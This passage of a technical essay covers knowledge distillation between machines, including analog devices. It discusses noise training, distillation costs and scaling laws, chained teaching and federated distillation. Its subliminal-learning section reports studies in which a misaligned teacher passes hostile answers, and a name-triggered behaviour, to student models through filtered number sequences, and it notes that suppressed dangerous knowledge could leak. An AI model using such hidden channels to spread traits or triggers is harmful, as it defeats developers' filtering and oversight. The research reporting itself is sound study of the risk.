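| No preparation | 46.3% |
| Noise training | 65.3% |
| Noise training and distillation | 67.5% |

Most of the recovery came from noise training. Distillation added about two percentage points, and less when the errors were smaller. On CIFAR-10, an easier task, Zhou and colleagues found that distillation let a network tolerate errors about 40% larger. They suggest that the high temperature makes the student's outputs less sensitive to small weight changes, which would make training more stable.

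In this experiment and in Büchel and colleagues' later work on language models, a digital network taught a simulated analog network that had started with the same weights. Distillation made these known weights more tolerant of errors. Hinton describes a different case, in which distillation has to transfer knowledge from a machine whose settings are unknown or useless on other machines.

Using one physical device to teach another would combine steps that researchers have tested separately. Engineers would record device A's outputs and use them as targets for online training on device B. Since online training already works with correct labels as targets, it should also work with A's outputs. Unlike correct labels, though, A's outputs would contain noise and change as A drifts. Engineers could run each input 100 times and average the results, which would reduce random noise to a tenth, but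 averaging would not remove drift or errors that A makes every time, so B would learn those too.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that, besides learning what the teacher's outputs show, a student can acquire traits that have no visible connection with its training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

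In the main experiment, both teacher and student were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model. The team told the teacher that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, and the team kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained the student on these sequences and asked it in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal. It answered "owl" 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

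More worrying traits spread in the same way. The team trained a larger model, GPT-4.1, to write insecure computer code, which is known to make a model behave badly in other ways. A student trained on this teacher's numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. This happened even though the filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave such answers about 8% of the time.

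Hidden references to owls or crime in the data probably don't explain the transfer. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences into a model's input instead of training it on them, its preferences didn't change. The trait also generally failed to pass between different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said the two started from the same weights.

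### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the role of the starting weights. Teacher and student both start at θ₀, and training moves the teacher a small distance ε in some direction *v*. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs on these inputs then change by about ε*Jv*. The student, still at θ₀, takes one training step to match the new outputs. If the loss is half the squared difference and the learning rate is η, the step is

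*s* = ηε *J*ᵀ*Jv*

The product of the student's step and the teacher's direction is

*s* · *v* = ηε ‖*Jv*‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as one that rewards liking owls, the student's step lowers it too, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the imitated outputs. This holds even if the student's inputs have nothing to do with owls.

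A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the effect. Its liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and its answer to an unrelated question is *a*. The teacher starts with both weights at 1. Training raises both to 1.1, so the teacher's liking for owls rises from 2 to 2.2 and its answer to the unrelated question rises from 1 to 1.1. Students then learn to answer the unrelated question with 1.1, which changes only *a*.

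| Student's starting weights (*a*, *b*) | Liking for owls before | Liking for owls after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the same as the teacher's | 2 | 2.1 |
| (2, 0), different from the teacher's | 2 | 1.1 |
| (1, 0), different, but with the same unrelated answer as the untrained teacher | 1 | 1.1 |

The first student picks up half of the teacher's change. The second initially likes owls just as much, but its unrelated answer starts at 2, so imitating the teacher makes it like owls less. The difference between their starting points outweighs the small change the teacher learned. The third student also has different weights, but its unrelated answer starts out the same as the teacher's, and it picks up the trait.

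Cloud and colleagues found all three patterns in a small network for handwritten digits. They gave both teacher and student extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and trained the teacher's ten ordinary outputs to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no digits or labels, but it could recognise digits well afterwards if it had started from the teacher's initial weights. With enough extra outputs, it came close to the teacher's accuracy. Students with different starting weights failed, but they recovered part of the effect if they first learned to match the untrained teacher's extra outputs, even when their network had a different design. In a version with only three extra outputs, their accuracy levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing.

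The theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not keep moving towards the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) checked this by repeating the digit experiment. Its students averaged 55% accuracy, though single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. About 78% of the training steps pointed in a direction that also improved digit recognition, but the alignment was weak, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The effect apparently builds up from many steps that each help very slightly.

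### Later tests of subliminal learning

Several studies from 2026 find that the effect in language models depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method trains two thin matrices, and the rank is the number of columns in the first. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf. The student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, 50% after training at rank 32, and only 10% after training at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared across the animals they tested.

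The prompt also mattered. The rank-32 student had trained with a standard opening line identifying it as Qwen. Wolves appeared in 20% of answers when the line named ChatGPT instead, and in 13% when there was no such line. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from training all the weights in three open models. Low-rank training wasn't enough by itself, because the traits spread with Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient steps, even when these fitted the data about equally well. Neither study explains the digit experiment, which trained a whole small network without low-rank matrices. "Artifact" may therefore fairly describe the effect in language models but not in neural networks generally.

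*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that more than a liking for owls can pass through this channel. The team taught a language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 weights. The network was newly made, so no student could have known the task beforehand. The teacher needed 50,000 examples, after which its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. It then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 general questions, and the team removed everything that contained digits or words from the task.

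A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens explained 38% of the variation. The best simple linear formula explains 27%, so the student had learned something about the random network, but not much. Tests with two other random networks gave weaker results. A student trained on the same teacher's sampled text explained 0%, though it learned to answer in the right format of four numbers. The probabilities therefore carried information that the sampled text did not.

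Sampled text was enough to improve a skill the student already partly had. A model that counted letters correctly 27% of the time improved to 60% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. All these results came from low-rank training, so they don't contradict Nief and colleagues. But developers commonly train models this way, so the effect can still matter in practice.

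Students may also acquire traits that only resemble the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that preferences often spread to similar colours. A trait can also transfer through text that contradicts it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher that loved a certain animal paraphrased other people's sentences. Training on these paraphrases raised the student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

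### Would unlike devices pass on hidden traits?

Analog devices that differ should mostly lack this channel. This is an inference from the theorem and from experiments on digital networks; Cloud and colleagues did not test physical devices. The theorem requires the teacher and student to compute the same function before the teacher learns the trait. Two mismatched devices compute different functions even with identical settings, and devices that learned separately also have different settings. These differences would probably outweigh the trait's weak signal, as in the second row of the owl table.

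In the digit experiment, networks with different weights, and even different designs, could pass on part of what they had learned once the student had imitated the untrained teacher. Similarly, if device B first learns to imitate device A closely, and A later acquires a new trait, B might pick up that trait from A's outputs on unrelated inputs. Some of this transfer might also occur between devices that start from shared settings and differ only slightly. It is least likely when a new device learns from a very different one for the first time.

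If the student model learns about the teacher only from its outputs on the chosen inputs, engineers would have less reason to worry about hidden traits, but the student would also miss any useful knowledge that those outputs don't reveal.

### Knowledge the teacher was trained to suppress

Developers sometimes want distillation to leave out some of a teacher model's knowledge. For example, they can train the teacher not to reveal dangerous information, but this may change only its answers while much of the information remains in its weights. Someone who has the weights might recover it with a little further training. A student that starts from random weights doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so if the teacher's outputs no longer contain the information, the student has no obvious way to learn it.

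Cloud and colleagues describe an earlier study that proposed distilling a model into a student with random starting weights, to remove unwanted properties while keeping the behaviour developers want. They warn that this might fail if teacher and student come from similar base models, because the unwanted property could pass through unrelated outputs. The method therefore depends on the random starting weights. A mismatched analog device would offer similar protection if the inference about unlike devices is right.

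Random weights don't protect against everything. In the experiment with the missing 3s, the student was smaller than its teacher and so could not have shared its weights, but it still learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits. Suppressed knowledge could leak in the same way if the teacher doesn't output dangerous answers but the probabilities it gives to unlikely answers still carry that knowledge. Training the student on sampled text would hide most of those probabilities, but would also lose the useful information they carry.

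## What distillation costs compared with copying

Copying a digital model takes only minutes. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each is a file of 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second can transfer in 160 seconds. Distillation takes far longer because it requires training a new model.

### Hinton's 100 bits per sentence

Hinton usually makes this comparison in bits. In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post, he estimated that a sentence carries "maybe 100 bits" and that people exchange about 10 bits a second. Digital copies that average their weights exchange trillions of bits a second, which in his view makes them billions of times better at sharing information. By his figures, the 16 trillion bits in the file equal 160 billion sentences, which would take a person about 50,000 years to say.

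Hinton's numbers vary. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, which is one bit per weight instead of 16. The abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page puts the advantage at a factor of millions. These figures are rough illustrations, and they leave out several things that make distillation easier than the bit count suggests.

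### Why the bit count overstates the gap

A student doesn't need the teacher's 16 trillion bits, because it can behave like the teacher with different settings. The weights also have more digits than the network needs. Xhameni and Lombardo's simulated memristor networks, for example, worked almost as well with just under 5 bits per weight, enough for 31 values.

A teacher's probabilities also contain far more data than a sentence does. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) used a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens. At four bytes per probability, the teacher's output for a single token of text takes up 129 kilobytes, or about a million bits. The outputs for 2 trillion tokens would fill 260 petabytes, 130,000 times the size of the trillion-weight file. The 100-gigabit link would take eight months to carry them.

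Most of those bits are of little use to the student. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the 128 largest probabilities for each token, the student's loss rose by 0.11, but the increase was at most 0.01 when the student also trained on the real next token. Storing only those 128 probabilities, with six bytes for each probability and its token together, would reduce the 260 petabytes to about 1.5.

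The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how hard the transfer is. A copied model works as soon as the file arrives, but a student model has to process every token and adjust its weights, and this computation is the main reason distillation is harder than copying.

### Distilling compared with training from data

Distillation saves computation only if it takes less than training the new machine on the original data without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple compared the two methods using 697 distillation runs. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities, on text the teachers had not seen in training.

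For a model with *N* weights that trains on *D* tokens of ordinary text, the team's results fit the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.220 + (3355 / *N*^0.408 + 18186 / *D*^0.431)^0.452

where *L* is the average loss per token on new text. Larger models and longer training both lower the loss, but never below 1.220. For a student with *N*_S weights that learns from a teacher on *D*_S tokens, the formula is

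*L*_S = *L*_T + *L*_T^(−2.549) · [1 + (*L*_T / 1.315 *L*_data)^11.1]^(−47) · (2243 / *N*_S^0.321 + 24181 / *D*_S^0.637)^0.764

Here *L*_T is the teacher's loss, and *L*_data is the loss the student would reach if trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The teacher's size and training affect the student's loss only through *L*_T. The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains longer, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a much better teacher is harder to imitate. Past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

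For a student with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text, the first formula predicts a loss of 2.37 if the student trains on the text alone. If the student learns from a teacher whose loss is 2.20, the second formula predicts 2.32, which closes about a third of the gap between them. Without a teacher, the student would need 36 billion tokens to reach 2.32.

The student needs fewer tokens with a teacher, but each token takes more computation. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. According to the first formula, a model with 2.4 billion weights reaches a loss of 2.20 after training on 48 billion tokens, so it can serve as the teacher.

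| Way to reach a loss of 2.32 | Training the student | Running the teacher | Training the teacher | Total (10²⁰ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on 36 billion tokens | 2.2 | – | – | 2.2 |
| Distillation on 20 billion tokens, teacher already exists | 1.2 | 1.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Distillation on 20 billion tokens, teacher trained for this purpose | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 9.1 |

In this example distillation only breaks even, and that result is approximate. The formulas can be off by about 1%, so the figure of 36 billion tokens could be anywhere from 28 to 47 billion.

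A smaller teacher trained on much more text can reach the same loss as a larger one and takes less computation to run. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distillation needs about three quarters of the computation of ordinary training for a student with 500 million weights, and about half for one with 10 billion. These figures probably leave out the computation used to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues say the figures include it, but they also find that distillation never saves computation when it is included.

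Ordinary training catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and computation. The team didn't test how these results change when students see only sampled text. Most of their models scored close to chance on tests of school mathematics, so we can't conclude much about reasoning from them.

When knowledge is tied to one machine, distillation has an advantage over retraining from data because the teacher has already been trained. Retraining may also be impossible. Developers usually keep the text they train a language model on, but a device that has learned for years from its own sensors may have no record of the data. Its successor then has to learn from the device itself, even if training on the data would have taken less computation.

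### What recent distilled models cost

In published work, distilling a language model often takes much less training than these formulas suggest, because the student has usually been trained on large amounts of text already. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, into six smaller models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each student went through 800,000 samples two or three times. Each sample was at most 32,768 tokens long, so one pass covered at most about 26 billion tokens.

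But the students were existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, which had already learned language and most of their facts from other data. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 tokens per weight, or 640 billion tokens for the student with 32 billion weights, and developers of small models typically use far more. The distillation taught these models a way of reasoning.

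The smaller Qwen3 models, from Alibaba, also learned from larger ones after their initial training. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases. The students first trained on text from teachers with 32 billion and 235 billion weights, and then on their own answers, which is called on-policy distillation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and led to a score of 74.4% on the AIME'24 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, took 17,920 GPU-hours and led to a score of 67.6%. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the company replicated the Qwen3 result, also with a fraction of the computing that reinforcement learning needs.

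Similarly, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's distilled models did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that a reward gives the student one number for a whole answer, while a teacher's probabilities give it feedback on every token. These comparisons show that distillation is a good way to improve an existing small model, but they don't measure how much of the teacher's ability passed to the student.

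A pretrained student may lack only a little of what its teacher knows. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced some of a student's token choices with the teacher's as the student answered, without changing the student's weights. The student scored 28.4% by itself and the teacher 76.9%. With about 23 randomly chosen corrections per answer, the student reached 36.1%, and with about 408 it reached 74.5%, or 97% of the teacher's score. Placing about 25 corrections more carefully added another 15 to 18 percentage points. The student could evidently produce most of each answer itself and went wrong at a limited number of points. Training it to avoid those mistakes on new problems is harder than correcting them one at a time.

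On-policy distillation also takes less compute than it used to. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), the student writes all its answers before training starts instead of during training, and the teacher evaluates them once. With a Qwen3 student of 1.7 billion weights and a teacher of 4 billion, 100 training steps took 5.0 GPU-hours instead of 56.8, and the results in the paper were often better too. The method would be especially useful if the teacher's machine were failing, because the machine would only have to last until it had evaluated the stored answers.

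A teacher can also supply all of the training text. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distilled two diffusion models without any of the original data. Training took 102 hours on A100 processors for MDLM and 1,827 hours on the newer H100 for Dream. The result is encouraging for machines whose training data no longer exists, although both teachers were digital and gave reliable outputs.

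All these figures leave out the computing time needed to produce the teacher. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) reports that time for a student with 1.7 billion weights that learned to carry out experiments in a text-based science game. With an existing teacher, preparation and student training took 281 GPU-hours, and the student succeeded in 46% of its attempts. When the team first trained a teacher for the game, the total was 1,217 GPU-hours, 96% of it for the teacher, and the student succeeded in only 39%. The two students learned by somewhat different methods, so the difference in success isn't due to the teachers alone.

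### Teaching a thousand machines

The requirements above are for one student. A developer can distil a digital model once and copy the result to every server, but if the students are analog devices whose knowledge is tied to their hardware, each new device has to be trained separately.

Suppose an analog computer has to pass its knowledge on to a thousand new ones. Assume that teaching one student takes a month, that a machine can teach only one student at a time, that a trained student can start teaching immediately, and that every student reaches 99% of its teacher's score on some test. If only the original machine teaches, the job takes a thousand months. If every trained machine takes on a new student each month, the number of trained machines doubles monthly and reaches 1,024, including the original, after ten months.

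On average, the machines in the chain are five rounds of teaching away from the original. The original's last student learned from it directly, while one machine is ten rounds away.

| Method | Time | Rounds of teaching since the original | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 83 years | 1 | 99% |
| Branching chain | 10 months | 5 on average, 10 at most | 95% on average, 90% at worst |
| Recorded outputs, all students at once | 1 month, plus the recording | 1 | 99% |
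| Digital copying in a branching chain | 27 minutes | – | 100% |

The branching chain saves time but no computation, because every machine still has to train. Training a student with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and running a teacher of the same size adds a third more. Analog hardware might use less energy per operation, but training methods that work without a model of the device, such as perturbation, may need many more operations.

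The chain also depends less on the survival of one machine. Suppose machines fail at random and last five years on average. A single teacher would train about 60 students before it failed, far short of a thousand. In the branching chain, the original is essential only for the first month, when it has a 1.7% chance of failing. After a few months, losing any one machine has little effect.

Recording the teacher's outputs is better than either method if the students can learn well from a recording. The recorded outputs are digital, so engineers can copy them exactly and train all thousand students at the same time. Two trillion tokens of text take only about 4 terabytes. The teacher has to produce the outputs just once, but this saves at most a quarter of the computation in the trillion-weight example, because the students' own training makes up the rest. The recording covers only the inputs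 that someone thought to include. Stored student answers are less convenient to share, since devices that differ make different mistakes and each would need its own set.

### What repeated distillation loses

The example assumes that every round lowers the score by the same 1%. Actual losses are less even, and an average score can hide the differences. *Teacher's pet* (2021) tested this with a version of CIFAR-100 that has many training photographs of some classes and few of others. The first model learned from the labels and taught a second, which taught a third, which taught a fourth.

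| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 44.2% | 3.0% |
| One round of distillation | 45.5% | 0.9% |
| Two rounds | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| Three rounds | 44.8% | 0.0% |

Average accuracy stayed slightly above the original model's throughout, but the little accuracy the model had on its worst classes disappeared. The loss is small in absolute terms because accuracy on those classes was already so low. Still, it suggests that a line of machines could keep passing general tests while losing what its members learned from rare cases.

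Errors can also accumulate when knowledge is distilled through a chain of models. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) examined chains in which a large image network teaches a smaller one, which teaches a still smaller one. Neighbouring networks shared many errors, and longer chains did not always produce better students. To address this, the paper has students learn from several earlier models at once. With mortal machines, some of those models might no longer exist, so engineers would need recordings of their outputs.

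*Reducing Spatial Fitting Error in Distillation of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) found that errors accumulated over successive rounds in image generators as well, and that two rounds gave the best results. In both studies, however, the students had smaller networks than their teachers or had to produce an image in fewer steps, so part of the loss might not occur between machines of equal ability.

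One weak machine can limit all its successors. Busbridge and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model in which knowledge consists of separate components, and larger models can represent more of them. A student learns only the components that both it and its teacher can represent. If a machine with 100 components teaches one with 60, which then teaches another with 100, the last learns only 60 components from its teacher. It could recover the other 40 only from data or from a recording of the first machine.

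Students don't always inherit their teachers' errors. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied mistakes such as ending a list too early. In on-policy distillation, the student receives feedback only on what it writes, so it may never learn a mistake that it doesn't already make. Qwen3 students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their samples were making it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 training steps. A student that didn't make the error at the start did not pick it up. The threshold for picking up the error varied between models, and one student learned it indirectly. That student often ran past the end of the list, and as the teacher corrected this, it also learned to stop too early.

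This could protect a line of machines from some of their predecessors' errors, but the line could lose some rare skills for the same reason. The protection would be weaker between machines of the same design with similar training, because they would tend to make the same rare mistakes.

Even one round of distillation can make a student worse when it has exactly the same abilities as its teacher. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used each of five reasoning models as its own teacher. The teacher copy had extra information that the student copy lacked, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Accuracy on competition problems fell by up to 17% of its original value. A similar problem could arise between analog machines if the old one had sensors or stored records that the new one lacked, because the new machine would learn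 to imitate answers without the information behind them.

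## How machines without common weights can pool what they learn

Distillation passes one machine's knowledge to another, while pooling combines what many machines have learned. Digital copies can pool by averaging their weight changes, but machines with different hardware can't. They can instead exchange their answers to a common set of inputs, the internal signals behind those answers, or the data they learned from.

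### Averaging answers

An output that stands for "dog" means the same thing in every network trained with the same labels, whereas a given weight can play a different role in each network. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018), which Hinton co-wrote, gives this as a reason for exchanging outputs instead of gradients.

Federated distillation applies the idea to a whole group. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, describe a version for networks of different designs. Every network first trains on a public dataset and then on its own private data. The group then repeats these steps:

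1. A server picks some inputs from the public dataset, and each machine calculates its scores for them.
2. The server averages the scores for each input and sends the averages back.
3. Each machine trains to bring its own scores closer to the averages, as in ordinary distillation.
4. Each machine trains briefly on its private data again.

With *m* machines, the target for a shared input *x* is

*f*_avg(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σₖ *f*ₖ(*x*)

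where *f*ₖ(*x*) is the answer of machine *k*. The formula contains no settings, so it also works for the two devices with gains of 1.2 and 0.8. Suppose A's data has taught it to output 0.6 for an input of 1, which takes a setting of 0.5, and B's data has taught it to output 0.9, which takes a setting of 1.125. The average answer is 0.75. A can produce it with a setting of 0.625 and B with 0.9375.

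Li and Wang tested the method on ten image networks with different numbers and widths of layers, using 5,000 shared images in each round. In one test, each network's private photographs showed only one kind of animal or object from each broad category. A network whose only large carnivores were wolves, for example, had to classify lions as large carnivores too. Across all the tests, the exchange raised accuracy by an average of 20% over what the networks achieved alone. The networks usually came within a few percent of the accuracy they would have reached by training on everyone's data. They had a lot to gain from the exchange because they had very little private data, as few as three images per class. Much weaker networks tended to lower the whole group's accuracy unless Li and Wang gave the weaker networks' answers less weight.

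### Comparison with averaging weights

Li and Wang's networks had different shapes, so nobody could average their weights. *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning for Communication-Efficient Collaborative Training with Non-IID Private Data* (2020) used identical networks and so could compare weight averaging with distillation. The image tests used 100 machines and the text tests used ten. The machines' private data differed sharply, and most machines in the image tests had pictures from only two classes. The shared inputs had no labels.

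| Task | One machine alone | Averaging weights | Averaging answers | Traffic, weights | Traffic, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 12.5 GB | 0.25 GB |
| Pictures of clothing | 18.6% | 76.3% | 79.0% | 15.6 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Film reviews | 50.0% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 116 MB | 5.1 MB |
| News topics | 16.2% | 66.8% | 72.8% | 1,163 MB | 7.0 MB |

The traffic columns give the total data sent to reach a fixed accuracy, including the shared inputs. That accuracy was different for each task. Averaging answers did about as well overall as averaging weights and took far less traffic. But these are small networks, and very uneven data is a hard case for averaging weights.

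A machine trained on only two of the ten classes provides little information about the other eight, so the average of many such machines' predictions is nearly even across all classes. The method therefore sharpens the average with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1. For example, average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Ordinary distillation instead uses a high temperature to flatten a confident teacher's predictions. On the pictures of clothing, the best result with sharpening was 79.0%, compared with 65.3% for the plain average with the same shared inputs.

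The shared inputs were essential. In the original form of federated distillation, from *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (2018), each device sends only its average answer for each class in its own data. In the 2020 comparison, this method reached 19.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, almost the same as a machine working alone. The devices already had correct labels for their own data, so the averaged answers added almost no information.

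A more recent experiment found that exchanging answers helped much less, even with shared inputs. In *TallyTrain*, Achanta and Reed (2026) gave ten image networks different parts of CIFAR-100 and a shared set of 10,000 correctly labelled photographs. Networks that trained on their own data and the shared photographs, without exchanging anything, reached 32.0% accuracy. Exchanging soft answers gave 31.8%. When the networks instead sent only their top choice for each photograph and trained on the votes, they reached 33.2%, with 400 times less traffic than soft answers. The smaller benefit makes sense because in the 2020 experiment the shared inputs had no labels except the machines' answers.

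Voting helps when some machines are confidently wrong. Suppose two machines each give "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, while a poorly trained third gives "dog" 0.99. The average probability of "dog" is 0.63, but "cat" wins the vote two to one. Voting is only useful if most machines are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes. When the shared inputs had no useful labels, training purely for agreement eventually collapsed, so Achanta and Reed phased out the exchange.

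They also report that accuracy levels off lower when machines exchange only answers than when they average weights, because answers can't convey the internal features that weights do. They recommend occasionally averaging weights as well, which mismatched analog devices can't do.

### Teaching one another during training

In codistillation, models teach one another while they are all still learning. Each model's loss penalizes differences from both the correct answer and the average answer of the other models. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) describes the aim as getting models to represent the same function without necessarily having the same parameters.

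Anil and colleagues used codistillation, in which models learn from each other's predictions, to speed up the training of a language model on web text. With ordinary data-parallel training, going from 128 graphics processors to 256 did not reduce the number of steps. When they codistilled two models on 128 processors each, training reached the same error in half as many steps. On ImageNet, two codistilling models reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps instead of 7,250.

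Another experiment tested whether the models were sharing what they had learned. Codistillation was only slightly better than ordinary training when both groups trained on the same text, but the improvement was much larger when each group had different text. Each model must therefore have learned something from the other about text it hadn't seen.

To get the other's predictions, however, each group periodically loaded a copy of the other's weights and ran it. Machines with different hardware can't do this, but Anil and colleagues also suggest a server that passes on predictions. Each machine would then have to make predictions on the other machines' training examples. It could do so with a delay, because predictions go out of date much more slowly than gradients, and those that were 50 steps old worked about as well as fresh ones.

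*Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) also relies on portable weights. The server collects the machines' networks, averages their weights and trains the resulting network to match their average answers. In one setting with 20 machines and CIFAR-10 photographs, this method reached 80% accuracy in 20 rounds, compared with 104 for federated averaging. Analog devices would have to process the server's inputs themselves and send back their answers, and the server couldn't start from averaged weights.

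More recent methods let language models exchange text. In *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026), a large model writes the beginnings of answers, a small model completes them, and both learn. The models in *Be My Tutor* (2026) give each other written feedback on their attempts. Each model then trains to answer as it would if it had already seen the feedback and a correct solution.

### What the traffic figures leave out

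Sattler, Marban and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation*, give a simple formula for the traffic in each round:

traffic = number of shared inputs × number of classes × bits per score

For 10,000 inputs, 1,000 classes and 16 bits per score, this comes to 20 megabytes per machine. A network with a billion 16-bit weights is 2 gigabytes, a hundred times as much. Compressing the answers can reduce the data sent further. Sattler and colleagues needed 760 megabytes of uploads to train a ResNet-18 to 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with weight averaging, 45 megabytes with full-precision answers, and 0.8 megabytes with answers compressed to about one bit per score.

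Their figures don't include sending out the 80,000 shared photographs. If each is 32 by 32 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, they take up 246 megabytes in total, about 300 times as much as the compressed answers. Machines need to download them only once, though, and may already have them.

A bigger omission is the computation. A machine that receives an averaged weight change only has to add it to its weights, which takes about a billion operations for a billion weights. With pooled answers, every machine has to answer the 10,000 shared inputs and then train on the pooled answers. If the network uses each weight once per input, this takes about 80 trillion operations per round, at two operations per weight for answering and six for training. Sattler and colleagues' compressed method adds to this, because every participating machine starts each round from random weights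 before learning the pooled answers.

The figures also don't measure knowledge that the shared inputs don't test. If one machine has learned to identify a rare fungus and the shared photographs contain no fungi, its answers will reveal little of that knowledge. The student that recognised 3s without seeing any shows that small probabilities can carry some knowledge, but voting removes them. Choosing good shared inputs therefore requires some idea of what the machines have learned. *FedEMA-Distill* (2026) assumes that the shared inputs cover every class, while *FedeKD* (2026) describes finding and selecting suitable public data as an unsolved practical problem.

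Language models have large vocabularies, so sending their answers may take more data than sending their weights. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports storing only the 256 highest of about 131,000 probabilities for each token, which still took about 2 kilobytes. At that rate, the answers for 10,000 shared texts of 1,000 tokens each would take up 20 gigabytes, ten times the size of the billion-weight network. Sending only the most likely token at each position would reduce this to about 30 megabytes.

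Language models with different vocabularies divide text differently, so their probabilities can't be compared directly. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) aligns the pieces and compares probabilities only for continuations that both models can express. Student models trained this way scored up to 1.8 points higher on average than those trained with the best competing method.

### Translating internal signals

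A network turns each input into vectors, or lists of numbers, before it produces an answer. These vectors contain more detail than the answer, but two networks may arrange the same information differently. Translating one network's vectors into the other's requires finding how the two arrangements correspond.

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) avoids the problem by describing each vector through its similarity to the vectors of chosen inputs, called anchors. Suppose network A represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input as (0.8, 0.6). Network B has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so its anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the new input is (−0.6, 0.8). The new input's two vectors look unrelated, but its similarities to the two anchors are 0.8 and 0.6 in both networks. A further layer trained on these similarities can therefore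 work with either network.

This only works if the two networks organise the inputs similarly. The results also depend on the choice of anchors, and using more anchors or updating them more often makes training require more computation. On analog hardware that drifts, engineers would have to rerun the anchors through each device periodically.

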